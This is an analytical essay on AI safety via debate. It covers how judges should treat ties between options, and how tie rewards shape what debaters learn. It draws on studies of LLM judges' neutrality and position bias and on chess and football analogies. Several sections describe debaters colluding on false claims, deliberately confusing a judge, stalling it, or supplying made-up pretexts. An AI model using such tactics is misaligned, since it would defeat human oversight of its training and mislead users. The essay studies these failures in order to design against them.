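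Giving Bob points for accepting discourages bad challenges. If he got nothing for accepting, he would lose nothing by trying a challenge with a 10% chance of success. If he gets half a point, challenging raises his expected score only when his chance of winning is above 50%. Barnes and colleagues describe a similar incentive in their own rules, where a debater who expects to lose gains from any objection that improves the odds, however weak.

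Agreement between the debaters does not prove that the list is right. In the debates run by Barnes and colleagues, judges could take a claim as true if both debaters accepted it, on the assumption that at least one was honest. Barnes and colleagues admit that this assumption may be false, but argue that it does not matter what the judge does when both debaters lie, because that does not change the best strategy. However, they had not worked out how the assumption would affect the training of AI systems. If both debaters do lie, the user can still receive a wrong list, even if the best strategy would have produced a different one.

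Zero-sum rewards protect against deliberate collusion. If both debaters know that the list wrongly includes B, either can raise its reward from a half to 1 by saying so. These rewards don't protect against a mistake that neither debater notices, and such mistakes are likely when one model plays both sides.

Irving and colleagues also worry that training could cycle. Debaters become honest, lose the ability to point out flaws because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. Debaters that agree on every list could lose that ability in the same way. Training against older versions of the model sometimes helps. Developers could also occasionally insert a wrong list, such as A, B and C, and check whether Bob still objects to B.

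### How many debates does a list need?

A single debate about a list takes little effort because it examines only what Bob disputes. Two alternatives check more of the list but require more effort.

| Design | Debates for 5 options | Debates for 20 options | What the judge learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One debate about the list | 1, plus 1 per correction | 1, plus 1 per correction | Whether the challenged decision is right |
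| One debate per option | 5 | 20 | Whether each option belongs on the list |
| One debate per pair | 10 | 190 | Which options beat which others |

In a comment on the post by Barnes and colleagues, a reader passes on the researcher Scott Garrabrant's suggestion that debaters could argue for any two propositions X and Y, instead of X and its negation. That would suit the design with one debate per pair. But for the five policies, the ten debates would produce four wins and six ties, and B would lose none of its debates. The judge would have to decide twice as many debates as with one per option and still not learn that B is never best.

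More debates also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If the judge gets each debate right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all five verdicts are correct 59% of the time and all ten only 35% of the time. A single debate needs only one correct verdict, but it depends on Bob to find any mistake in the answer.

If Bob cannot find mistakes, the judge could check decisions at random. This works poorly for lists because a list, like a long proof, fails if a single part is wrong. With one mistake among five decisions, a random check finds it one time in five, and it would take 14 independent checks to reach a 95% chance of finding it. Checking each option once takes fewer checks and is certain to reach the mistake. When there are few options and the stakes are high, one debate per option seems best. A single debate is enough for most training, where occasional missed mistakes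 matter less.

### Challenges that rest on value judgements

Further argument can reduce some of these challenges to arithmetic, such as whether B is ever best. It can reduce others to questions of fact, such as whether a policy would delay treatment, even if the debaters disagree about the evidence. But it can't reduce the question of whether 0.48 is a permissible weight on benefit to either.

The debaters can still help the judge with that last question by explaining how many years of life a point of benefit represents, or by showing that the judge accepted a similar trade in another case. If the judge knows all this and still has to decide whether the trade is reasonable, there may be no smaller question left to debate.

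Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* gives the example of two people who disagree about income tax. One wants to raise it to promote equality, and the other opposes this because they think enterprise deserves its reward. Each can accept that the other has a good argument and still disagree, because they rank the two values differently. An algorithm cannot supply the ranking, but once someone has ranked the values, it can work out which arguments to accept, provided that no arguments based on the same value attack each other in a circle.

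A missing criterion can raise both kinds of question. Bob can use staffing records to show that a policy is hard to administer, but the judge has to decide whether that matters apart from its effect on patients. Whether something has been double counted can also depend on values. Unequal access may lower the benefit score because some patients go untreated, so Bob could argue that equal access is counted twice if it is also a separate criterion. But someone who thinks fairness matters apart from its effect on health can reasonably keep both criteria.

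The theory of debate has little to add here because it takes the judge's answers as given. If the judge says that 0.48 is permissible, a debate can help ensure that the list follows from that answer, but not that the answer is right. Another judge could say that 0.48 is not permissible and receive a different list, even if neither debater made a mistake.

Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote among several judges as one way to deal with a judge's bias. On a question of value, the vote would hide the judges' disagreement. It would be better to tell the user how the judges split and that C's place on the list depends on that split.

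Developers could also settle the range before the debate and allow debaters to challenge only facts and calculations. This would come closer to the safety case by Buhl and colleagues, which excludes questions that involve value judgements. The debaters would have less room to manipulate the judge, but they couldn't object to a range that was wrong from the start.

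## Do judges declare ties where they should?

Letting a judge declare a tie helps the user only if the judge does so on the right questions. A judge that gets this wrong can leave the user unaware that one option is better, or that another option was just as acceptable as the declared winner. Most available measurements show how often AI judges decline to choose, not whether they do so in the right cases.

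### One model in four roles

Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, put about 900 contested questions to five language models. The questions come from ten datasets and range from moral dilemmas to matters of taste, such as whether a large social circle is better than a few close friends. Each question has two opposing answers. When a dataset recorded people's answers, the researchers generally kept only questions on which at most 70% agreed.

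Every model took four roles, and in each of them it could stay neutral.

- As an answerer, it could say yes, no or that the question was debatable.
- As a pairwise judge, it read a short answer for each side and chose A, B or a tie.
- As a pointwise judge, it scored each answer separately, and equal scores counted as a tie.
- As a debate judge, it read three rounds of argument between two other copies of itself and chose A, B or a tie.

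The table gives the share of neutral results, averaged over the ten datasets.

| Model | Answerer | Pairwise judge | Pointwise judge | Debate judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 61% | 6% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 11% | 33% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | under 1% | 38% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | under 1% | 29% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 13% | 33% | 38% |

All five models were much less neutral when they compared two answers than when they answered the question themselves. Asked whether people should become vegetarian, GPT-4o replied that it depends on the individual. When it compared two answers to the same question, it chose the vegetarian side all three times.

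Debate judges declared more ties than pairwise judges did, for every model. This may not be an effect of the debate itself, because the instructions also differed. Pairwise judges were asked which assistant had answered the question better, so they could regard the question as open and still prefer the better-written answer. Debate judges were asked which answer was correct, and could declare a tie if both were equally correct or incorrect. That wording gave them no way to say that two options were on a par rather than equal.

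The number of ties depended far more on the judge than on the debaters. When copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku debated, Haiku as judge declared a tie 8% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B 64% of the time. When other models debated, Haiku's rate never exceeded 11%. To interpret a tie, a user therefore needs to know how often that judge declares one.

Llama 3.1 8B may simply declare a lot of ties, whatever the question. As a debate judge, it declared ties between 45% and 75% of the time on every dataset. One dataset asks which of two hypotheses better explains how a short story ends. The model called 59% of those questions ties as a judge, but was neutral on only 10% of them as an answerer. Its high tie rate may make it look like the best debate judge in the table, because people disagree about all these questions. The benchmark has no questions chosen for having a clear winner, so it can't show whether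 the model would declare ties on those too.

A judge can also declare many ties for reasons unrelated to the question, and those ties give the user no information about the options. In a side experiment, Radharapu and colleagues gave GPT-4o one-word answers to compare. On matters of taste, it declared ties 99% of the time, up from 22% with full answers, because it rated both replies equally unhelpful.

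The prompt also has to state the option. On questions where web sources conflict, GPT-4o was neutral 85% of the time when the prompt offered neutrality and 31% of the time when it did not.

It is also unclear whether every question in the benchmark should end in a tie. On some, such as "Are there parallel universes?", the judge lacks information, and on others, people with firm views may disagree. Radharapu and colleagues accept that a developer may want a model to take a stand on some contested questions. Their results show that a model's neutrality when answering does not carry over to judging, but they do not establish how many ties would have been correct.

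### What "unresolved" meant in a debate about free will

In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, Giovannelli and Kent (2026) let an AI judge leave individual disputes undecided. A domain is defeasible if better reasoning could in principle defeat any position in it. In their main experiment, two agents, one playing an empiricist and the other a supernaturalist, debated whether free will exists. Each challenged the other's claims over five rounds, and a third agent judged every challenge together with its rebuttal. All three agents ran on OpenAI's o4-mini.

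The judge scored the challenge and the rebuttal from 0 to 1 on logic, ethics or both. It upheld the side whose overall score led by at least a set threshold, and called the exchange unresolved if neither did. The threshold appears to be 0.15 in the published examples.

| What the judge scored | Challenge upheld | Rebuttal upheld | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic only | 58.6% | 33.5% | 7.8% |
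| Logic and ethics equally | 63.7% | 24.5% | 11.8% |
| Ethics only | 13.5% | 13.3% | 73.2% |

Each row covers ten debates of about 50 exchanges. The rise from 7.8% to 11.8% is weak evidence that a second criterion creates hard choices, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap and the rise may be chance. The jump to 73.2% is far too large to be chance, but Giovannelli and Kent report that most of the exchanges contained no ethical dispute, so a judge looking only at ethics had little to separate the two sides.

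One exchange does look like a trade-off. The empiricist claimed that the unexplained variation in some brain recordings was measurement noise, and the supernaturalist asked how anyone could know that. The judge gave the empiricist 0.8 for logic and the supernaturalist 0.6. It gave the empiricist 0.3 for ethics and the supernaturalist 0.5, on the grounds that denying free will undermines people's autonomy. Logic and ethics were weighted equally, so both sides scored 0.55 and the exchange was unresolved, even though the judge wrote that the empiricist had answered the objection.

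This still doesn't test parity. The verdict concerned one objection about brain recordings, and whether variation is noise is a factual question, not an ethical one. The weights were also fixed at one half each, so the judge never considered whether other weights were reasonable.

Because of the threshold, the exchange would remain unresolved even if the empiricist's logic score rose to 0.9, making its overall score 0.60 against 0.55. That looks like parity under the small-improvement test, although the judge's scores would then put the empiricist ahead. Any judge that ignores small gaps will produce ties like this.

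The overall results depended on which values the judge applied. The empiricist had the better record in eight of ten debates when the judge scored logic alone, and the supernaturalist did in nine of ten when it scored ethics alone. Reporting both results, with the standard behind each, would have been more informative than naming either side the winner.

### Debates on subjective questions

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) observe in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* that earlier debate experiments relied on questions with known answers. Their own experiments used subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas but also some contentious ones, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. Four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) debated each other, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

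Before the debates, the researchers asked each model for its own view of every question. They then described a judge who would probably disagree with the model and let it choose a side. The models tended to choose the side they expected the judge to like. They were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, but when another model compared their arguments directly, it rated the ones that contradicted their beliefs as better written and more relevant.

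Carro and colleagues measured how often the judge picked each debater's side. They could not calculate the judge's accuracy because they had no correct answers to compare against, and they did not set out to test whether it should have picked a side at all. The choice of judge matters here because Claude 3.5 Haiku declared the fewest ties of the five debate judges that Radharapu and colleagues tested.

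The selection of questions also limits what the study can show about ties. The study began with 300 questions and dropped any on which a model's answer changed with the wording, which left 145. That is sensible in a study of beliefs, but it may have removed many of the most evenly balanced questions.

In October 2026 the same group studied human and AI judges, again using questions with known answers. The paper's survey of earlier work cites only the 2025 study for subjective questions, although Radharapu and colleagues had also run debates on such questions. Debate helped the human judges, but the results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was just short of statistically significant.

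Judges in that study also rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and Carro and colleagues found that people's most confident verdicts after a debate were more reliable. Judges can use such a score to express doubt, but not to express certainty that two options are on a par.

The study also tested panels, and weighted voting raised the accuracy of groups of people from 45.8% to 65.3%. When similar judges deliberated, those in the minority abandoned correct answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. If panels behave the same way on questions of value, deliberation could turn a real division of opinion into an apparent winner.

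In the debates on contested questions, the two sides always defended opposite answers. Radharapu and colleagues even used another copy of the model to stop debaters from conceding. Neither debater argued for a tie, so a judge could reach one only without help. These experiments did not test whether a debater can persuade a judge that neither option is better, or whether the judge would accept that argument only when it is true.

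### When the order of the answers decides

A judge with no good reason to prefer either answer may pick one because of where it appears. The usual check is to show the judge the same pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) did this with 1,120 pairs of answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of them, Qwen3-4B on 44.4% and Llama 3 8B on 76.2%.

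The direction of the bias is hard to predict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the answer it saw first on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries of texts, the same model strongly favoured the second. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so even more strongly. Of the 908 pairs on which order affected its verdict, it chose the second summary both times on 794 and the first both times on one. A developer therefore cannot correct for the bias by subtracting a fixed amount, and a debater who can influence the order of presentation can exploit it.

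Speaking order also matters. Carro and colleagues found in 2025 that the judge significantly favoured the second debater when debaters took turns, which let the second answer the first within each round. In their 2026 study, they had both sides write at the same time and swapped the order of the arguments.

Averages over all pairs reveal little about close ones, where a tie is most likely to be right. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) provides indirect evidence about these pairs. When reversing the order of the answers left the verdict unchanged, four AI judges agreed with the reference about which answer was better 60% to 69% of the time. When the verdict flipped, they agreed 47% to 51% of the time, which is about chance. Flips seem to cluster where the judge cannot tell the answers apart, but one answer is still better according to the reference, so these pairs are not equal in quality even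 though the judge finds them close.

This matters because some developers record flipped verdicts as ties. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends judging each pair in both orders and recording a tie if the verdicts disagree. The rule avoids naming an arbitrary winner, but such a tie shows only that the judge was inconsistent.

*Tampered ML* (2026) shows how misleading such a tie can be. AI judges compared original machine-learning research with versions containing a planted flaw, so every pair had a right answer. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the more capable judges, but it still showed one of the most visible effects from the order in which the two versions appeared. In 92% of the pairs where it chose the original in one order but not the other, its explanation for the correct choice identified the planted flaw, so recording a tie would have discarded a sound reason for naming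 a winner.

A better record separates the judge's preference from the effect of position. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) does this with a five-step scale, from +2 if the first answer is much better, through 0 for a tie, to −2 if the second is much better. If v₁ is the verdict in the original order and v₂ the verdict after the swap, then

preference = (v₁ − v₂)/2 and position bias = (v₁ + v₂)/2.

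A judge who declares a tie in both orders gets 0 for preference and 0 for position bias. A judge who calls whichever answer comes first slightly better in both orders gets a preference of 0 and a position bias of 1. The simpler rule would count both cases as ties, although only the first judge declared one. In tests with 500 items per judge, the preferences of the DeepSeek and Qwen judges tracked quality despite a small bias towards the second position, while the verdicts of Nemotron, an Nvidia model, depended mostly on position.

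### A third verdict in Scottish courts

Until recently, Scottish juries could choose between guilty, not guilty and not proven, and the last two were both acquittals. *Scottish Jury Research* (Ormston, Chalmers and colleagues, 2019) studied the effect of the third verdict with 64 mock juries. Jurors watched a filmed trial for rape or assault and then deliberated. Some juries could return any of the three verdicts, and others could return only guilty or not guilty.

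Jurors were less likely to favour a guilty verdict when not proven was available. The researchers concluded that removing it might lead more jurors to favour conviction in finely balanced trials. They also found that jurors disagreed about what not proven meant and how it differed from not guilty. In 2025 the Scottish Parliament abolished the verdict for trials starting from January 2026, and raised the threshold for conviction from a simple majority of jurors to two thirds.

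A third option can change how often people choose the other two, so developers of AI debate should not expect a tie option to affect only the cases it was meant for. The jurors' confusion is also a reason to define the tie in the instructions. The comparison is limited, though, because whether the accused committed the crime is a question of fact. A juror who chose not proven usually doubted the evidence, which is closer to lacking information than to finding two options on a par. Not proven also favoured the accused, who went free, while a tie between two policies favours neither.

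### The missing experiment

Testing whether judges declare ties where they should requires questions whose correct verdicts are known in advance, including some where the correct verdict is that nobody wins. The health-service case is a simple source of such questions because the correct verdict follows from the scores and permissible weightings given to the judge.

| Policies compared | Permissible weights on benefit | Correct verdict | Verdict if the first policy gains 0.2 on both criteria |
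|---|---|---|---|
| B and D | 0.4 to 0.7 | B wins | B wins |
| A and E | 0.4 to 0.7 | A wins | A wins |
| A and C | 0.5 only | Equal | A wins |
| A and C | 0.4 to 0.7 | On a par | On a par |

The second row identifies judges who declare a tie whenever each option is better on something. The last column identifies judges who treat every tie as the same kind, because a small improvement should settle the third comparison but not the fourth. The real test would need many such cases, with varied subjects and numbers, so that judges could not learn the pattern.

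Researchers should count four kinds of error separately. A judge can declare a tie when one option is better (a false tie), name a winner when the options are equal or on a par (a false winner), name the wrong winner, or call options equal when they are on a par.

A single accuracy score would hide these differences. Suppose a test has 200 questions with a clear winner, 200 with equal options and 200 with options on a par. A judge who always declares a tie is right about whether there is a winner on 400 of the 600 questions, or 67%, but declares 200 false ties. A judge who always names a winner declares no false ties but names 400 false winners. Most debate experiments include only questions with a clear winner, and on those 200 questions the second judge could score 100%.

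About 200 questions of each kind would also give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in an error rate from 20% to 10%, at the usual 5% significance level. This assumes that each condition uses different questions. Reusing the same questions would usually require fewer.

Each judge should see every pair in both orders, and the results should report verdicts that change with the order separately from ties that the judge declared. To measure what debate adds, the experiment should compare judges who read a debate with judges who see only the question and the scores. In some debates, one debater should argue for a tie, sometimes correctly and sometimes not, so that the results can distinguish judges who recognise a good argument for a tie from judges who accept every such argument.

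When the questions state the scores and weightings, researchers can check the answers, but they learn only whether a judge can apply a rule it was given. A second set of questions should leave the weightings open, as most real choices do. Researchers could not mark those verdicts right or wrong, but they could check whether a judge that declares a tie still does so when the question is reworded. They could also check whether its stated reason for the tie matches how it responds when one option is slightly improved.

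## What do debaters learn when a tie earns reward?

A judge who declares a false tie misleads one user. If developers also train the debaters on that verdict, they become more likely to reuse the arguments that produced the tie. The strength of this effect depends on how much reward a tie earns.

Suppose a win earns 1, a loss earns 0 and a tie earns t for each side. Let p be Alice's chance of winning if both debaters argue on until the judge names a winner, so Bob's chance is 1 − p. Alice does better with a tie when t is greater than p, and Bob does when t is greater than 1 − p. Both prefer a tie when

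1 − t < p < t,

which is possible only if t is above 0.5.

| Reward for a tie | Both prefer a tie when p is | Both prefer a winner when p is | What a side with p = 0.2 gains from a tie | Total reward in a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | between 0.4 and 0.6 | never | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | never | never | 0.3 | 1 |
| 0.3 | never | between 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Giving each debater half a point for a tie keeps the game zero-sum, but a debater who is likely to lose still gains by confusing the judge. If Alice has a weak case and her probability of winning, p, is 0.2, a tie raises her expected reward from 0.2 to 0.5 and lowers Bob's from 0.8 to 0.5. Bob has an equal incentive to clear up the confusion, so the result depends on whether causing it or clearing it up is easier.

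If a tie earns each debater 0.6, the debaters may not want to resolve their disagreement. Two evenly matched debaters can each expect 0.5 if they keep arguing and 0.6 if they tie, so both do better by not pointing out each other's mistakes. They can collude without exchanging messages, since each can learn separately that a tie earns more than an even contest. In self-play, where one model argues both sides, the model averages 0.5 when every debate has a winner and 0.6 when every debate is a tie.

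With a tie reward of 0.3, Alice gains only 0.1 by confusing the judge, while Bob loses 0.5. But if policies A and C in the health-service case are on a par, reporting this honestly earns each debater 0.3, whereas a coin flip for the win would earn each 0.5 on average. Both would therefore rather the judge name a winner, whoever it is. They might learn to offer the judge a pretext, such as a made-up reason to give benefit slightly more than half the weight, and the user would then hear that A is better.

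An attempt to confuse the judge can also fail. If Alice loses the debate when it fails, the attempt raises her expected reward only if its chance of success is above p/t, where p is her chance of winning without it and t is the reward for a tie. With p = 0.2, that threshold is 33% when t = 0.6, 40% when t = 0.5 and 67% when t = 0.3. A lower t discourages the tactic, but less so for a debater with a very weak case. At p = 0.05, a 17% chance of success is enough even when t = 0.3.

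### Two ways to keep a judge undecided

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study a simple model in which debaters can stall a judge who makes no reasoning errors. The world is a long list of features that both debaters can see. Each debater gives a number from 0 to 1 as its answer and then reveals N features, one per round. A debater earns more reward the closer its own answer is to the judge's final belief and the further its opponent's answer is from that belief.

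Suppose the question is whether an odd number of K switches are on, and each switch is equally likely to be on or off. Until the judge has seen every switch, the probability of an odd number stays at one half. If each debater can reveal only N switches and K is greater than N, neither can reveal them all alone, and the only optimal answer is one half, although the truth is always 0 or 1. Both debaters know the right answer, but under these rules both learn to say "fifty-fifty", which looks just like a tie to the user.

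The other method is to raise an unlikely problem with an equally unlikely solution. Bob might say that policy A would breach a contract with a supplier, knowing that the contract contains an exemption. The judge's confidence in A drops sharply until Alice spends a round producing the exemption. In a harsher version of the model, each such claim takes several rounds to answer. If each takes three rounds and Alice has six, two claims use up all of them.

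Developers can look for signs of this. Kovařík and Carey show that when the debaters' answers are far apart under optimal play, whoever speaks last has a large advantage. They conclude that a debate is probably a poor guide to the truth if reversing the speaking order changes the rewards a lot. Irving and colleagues suggest asking the judge for an opinion after different statements. If the judge's opinion still swings with each new statement at the end of a debate, developers can learn little about the options from a tie declared at that point.

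### Should both sides lose when the judge is confused?

In *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, Vojtěch Kovařík argues against withholding reward from both debaters when developers can tell that the judge is confused. He imagines a debater who notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in the opponent's proposal. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5 percentage points but also create a 10% chance of confusing the judge.

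He doesn't give the chance of winning before the debater speaks, so the starting point of 0.50 is an assumption added here. If the chance rises to 0.55 whenever the judge follows the point, pointing out the flaw is worth

- 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545 if a confused judge means a draw
- 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.495 if a confused judge means that both sides lose.

Staying silent is worth 0.5, so the debater mentions the flaw only under the first rule. Under the second, the user may act on a proposal that one debater knew was fatally flawed.

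The result of this example depends on its numbers. If 0.55 is the overall chance of winning, with the 10% risk of confusion already included, speaking up has an expected reward of 0.55 even when confusion earns nothing. If 0.55 is instead the chance of winning when there is no confusion, the debater speaks up whenever a tie earns more than 0.05. Raising the risk of confusion to 20% raises that threshold to 0.3. The argument is therefore strong against giving ties no reward, but weaker against giving them somewhat less than half a point.

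The penalty also discourages the debater who is ahead from speaking up, because that debater has the most to lose from a confused judge. If debate works at all, that debater is more often the one telling the truth. With the same 5-point gain and 10% risk, a debater who gets nothing for a confused judge speaks up only if its chance of winning starts below 45%. When confusion earns half a point, the cut-off rises to 95%.

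Kovařík argues more generally that almost any departure from fully adversarial rewards will make debaters choose between exposing flaws and protecting their combined reward. To check a new rule, he suggests imagining the debaters as greedy and extremely clever people and asking whether the rule gives them a conflict of interest. He accepts that penalising both sides might improve ordinary discussions between people, which have a different purpose.

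The half point that lets an honest debater risk a difficult argument also rewards a dishonest one for causing confusion. Adjusting t can't encourage the honest risk without also rewarding the confusion, so the judge has to treat the two cases differently, for example by making the tie a claim that one debater defends and the other can defeat.

### Paying both sides for honesty

A more generous rule would reward both debaters whenever both seem honest. Irving and colleagues considered this because training a system to be as convincing as possible sounds uncomfortably close to training it to deceive. They concluded that the rule would probably make this problem worse. Nobody can define honesty in advance, so the judge could reward only what looks honest, and the debaters could collude on false statements that agree with each other.

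In the health-service case, Alice and Bob might both vouch for the same inflated benefit score for policy A. If agreement earns each of them a full point, then t is 1 and both prefer a tie in every debate where the result is uncertain. Neither would gain by showing that the score is inflated.

Abram Demski nevertheless makes a case for rewards that are not zero-sum in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. In this version, the judge rules after every turn. A debater gets 1 point for what looks like a decisive refutation of the previous statement, and the opponent loses 2. Conceding or saying something unconvincing earns nothing. The points add up over the debate, which can stop after any turn.

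In Demski's example, a person asks what to do with a $100 bill. One system suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that the person might have to move to a flat that bans pets, and suggests bringing doughnuts to work instead. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues avoid sugar, and the second concedes. Each has gained 1 point and lost 2, so both finish with −1. If the second system had conceded at the start, both would have finished with 0.

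The heavier penalty is meant to make a beaten debater stop. Suppose Alice has no honest reply left but can think of a convincing lie, and there is a 10% chance that the debate will end before Bob can refute it. If she loses 1 point for being refuted, the lie earns her 1 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 points on average, so she lies. If she loses 2 points, it earns her 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 on average, so she concedes.

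Rohin Shah replied in the comments that the same penalty can lead an honest debater to concede. Suppose Alice opens with a lie. Bob gains 1 point by refuting it, but then loses 2 if she responds with another convincing lie. If the chance of that is 60%, refuting her is worth 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.2 on average, so he does better by conceding. With a 1-point penalty, refuting her would be worth 0.4. Demski agreed that this was a serious problem, because the chance of a second lie succeeding would have to stay below 50% in every case.

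Shah also argued that the change isn't needed. Honesty already wins under zero-sum rules if the debate is long enough for an honest line of argument to reach a statement that nobody can convincingly refute. If every statement has a convincing refutation, nothing in the game separates honest players from dishonest ones, and no scoring rule can make honesty the only stable outcome. Demski later added a note conceding that the post gives little reason to prefer the new scoring.

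Shah made the stronger argument in this exchange, but Demski identified a problem with any rule that lets debaters agree. One debater concedes at once if both are honest or if both are avoiding the risk of losing points, so the developer sees the same short debate in either case. Short debates also give the model little practice at exposing lies.

### Graded scores

Irving and colleagues proposed graded scores from −1 to 1, which, unlike these schemes, keep the game zero-sum. A tie scores 0, and a narrow loss reduces a debater's reward much less than a heavy one.

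The idea comes from Go, where a player who is behind may start a large and risky fight. This lowers the player's expected final score but improves the chance of winning, and only winning counts. Similarly, a debater who is behind may search for a subtle argument that has some chance of proving important, which is useful, or may gamble on a misleading one.

Suppose Alice is slightly behind and will score −0.2 if she argues plainly. A misleading claim would give her a 20% chance of scoring 0.5 and an 80% chance of scoring −0.8. If only winning counts, she makes the claim because it raises her chance of winning from zero to 20%. With graded scores, she argues plainly because the claim would lower her average score from −0.2 to −0.54.

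Graded scores also reduce what a narrow loser can gain from confusing the judge. Suppose a confused judge gives 0. If Alice would otherwise have scored −0.2, she gains only 0.2 by confusing the judge. If debates were scored only as wins or losses, her narrow loss would count as −1, so she would gain a full point. A debater who is far behind still has reason to confuse the judge, since moving from −0.9 to 0 is a large gain.

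The drawback is that the judge has to supply more information. Irving and colleagues say it is unclear how to ask people for such scores, but note that many noisy win-or-lose verdicts can serve the same purpose. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, for example, eight yes-or-no votes produce a reward with nine possible values.

### What a tie does to the gradient

To see what training does with these rewards, consider a policy-gradient method, which makes a model's statements more or less likely depending on how well they turned out. In its simplest form, the change to the model after one debate is proportional to

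(reward − baseline) × ∇ log π(s),

where π(s) is the probability that the model makes statement s, and ∇ log π(s) is the direction in which to adjust the model to make s more likely. The baseline is the reward that the developer expected. If the reward is higher, training pushes the statement up, and if it is lower, training pushes the statement down.

With a baseline of 0.5, a tie that earns half a point produces a push of zero, so the model learns nothing from the debate. If the judge instead names a winner at random, the push is +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, which adds noise that splitting the point avoids. These pushes average out to zero, but slowly. Over 100 such debates, the average push typically differs from zero by about 0.05, which is as large as the average push for a statement that raises the chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.55.

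Splitting the reward evenly also wastes debates, because a tied debate provides no learning signal. If 40% of questions end in an even split, developers need about 1.7 times as many debates to get the same number with a signal. A debater who gave an excellent explanation of why A and C are on a par also gets no more credit than one who tied without saying anything useful.

Training can favour confusion even when the push on it is zero, because the push on the alternatives can be negative. If Alice argues honestly, she has a 20% chance of winning, so her average reward is 0.2 and the average push on her honest statements is −0.3. If she reliably confuses the judge into a tie, the push is zero. Training therefore makes her honest statements less likely, and the confusing ones become more likely by comparison.

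Changing the baseline doesn't help. Irving and colleagues mention that policy-gradient methods use a second network during training to predict rewards and reduce noise. If that network correctly predicts 0.2 for Alice's position, subtracting the prediction gives her honest statements an average push of zero and the tie a push of +0.3. The gap is still 0.3, and it determines which kind of statement she learns to make.

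When a tie earns something other than half a point, even accurate ties produce a push. Suppose half of all debates end in ties and the baseline is the average reward. If a tie earns 0.6, the average is 0.55, and each tie gives both sides a push of +0.05 towards whatever they said. If a tie earns 0.3, the average is 0.4 and the push is −0.1, so debaters would learn to avoid ties on the questions where a tie is the right answer.

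### Agreed draws in chess

Under the usual scoring in tournament chess, a draw gives each player half a point, so each game is zero-sum. Yet Moul and Nye (2009), in *Did the Soviets collude?*, found signs in championship chess between 1940 and 1978 that Soviet players in international tournaments colluded by deliberately drawing against each other to save effort for foreign opponents. The results did not fit honest competition between the Soviet players.

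Soviet players won all five of the period's Candidates tournaments, the leading international events studied. In simulations, the chance of this was 60% with collusion and 25% without it. This ratio of 2.4 to 1 would be modest evidence alone, but it supplements the tests on the games themselves.

Scoring a draw as half a point did not stop Soviet chess players from colluding, because they cared about more than the current game. Two Soviet players who drew with each other both gained on the rest of the field, and their federation gained whichever of them won the tournament. Irving and colleagues argue that debaters who remember earlier debates have no reason to play differently, because every debate is zero-sum. That holds as long as a debater's reward depends only on those debates. If developers rank debaters against a large pool and keep the best ones, two debaters can both gain by drawing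 with each other, as the Soviet players could.

The value of a tie also depends on what happens after it. In the last classical game of the 2018 world chess championship, Magnus Carlsen offered Fabiano Caruana a draw from a better position. *AI-powered mechanisms as judges* (2022) explains that Carlsen was much stronger at fast chess, which would decide the match if it was level. He won the tie-break 3–0. If his chance of winning it was, say, 75%, the draw was worth 0.75 to him. Likewise, a tie in a debate is truly worth half a point only if nothing else depends on how the tie is later broken.

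In chess, draws become more common as players improve. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (2026) puts the draw rate at up to about 65–75% among elite players and 95% among the best engines. If debaters tied as often as the best engines draw, only one debate in 20 would have a winner, and training with half-point ties would become very slow. The ties could be good news if both debaters gave the right answer, but both might instead have learned to play safe, and a developer couldn't tell which from the tie rate alone.

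### Three points for a win

Football offers a test of what happens when a tie is worth less. Leagues used to give two points for a win and one for a draw. England began giving three points for a win in 1981, and most other European leagues followed in the 1990s. This lowered t, the value of a draw as a fraction of a win, from 0.5 to about 0.33, close to the drop from 0.5 to 0.3 considered above.

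The effect on draws was smaller than the payoffs alone would suggest. Dargahi and Reilly (2024) review the research in *Assessing an experimental rule change in the pay-offs* and find mixed evidence of modest effects at most.

| Study | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Parinduri (2016), *Does the Three-Point Rule Make Soccer More Exciting?* | German top division | No evidence of more decisive games |
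| Dilger and Froböse (2018), *Effects of the Three-Point Rule in German Amateur Football* | Amateur leagues in Westphalia | Significantly fewer draws and more goals |
| *Why the three-point rule failed to sufficiently reduce the number of draws* | 24 countries | Slightly fewer draws, but still 18% more than expected |

The study of 24 countries attributes the remaining draws to loss aversion, people's tendency to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. A team drawing late in a match may protect its one point even when attacking would earn more points on average. Training on average reward doesn't build this bias into a debater, so debaters might respond to a change in t more sharply than footballers did.

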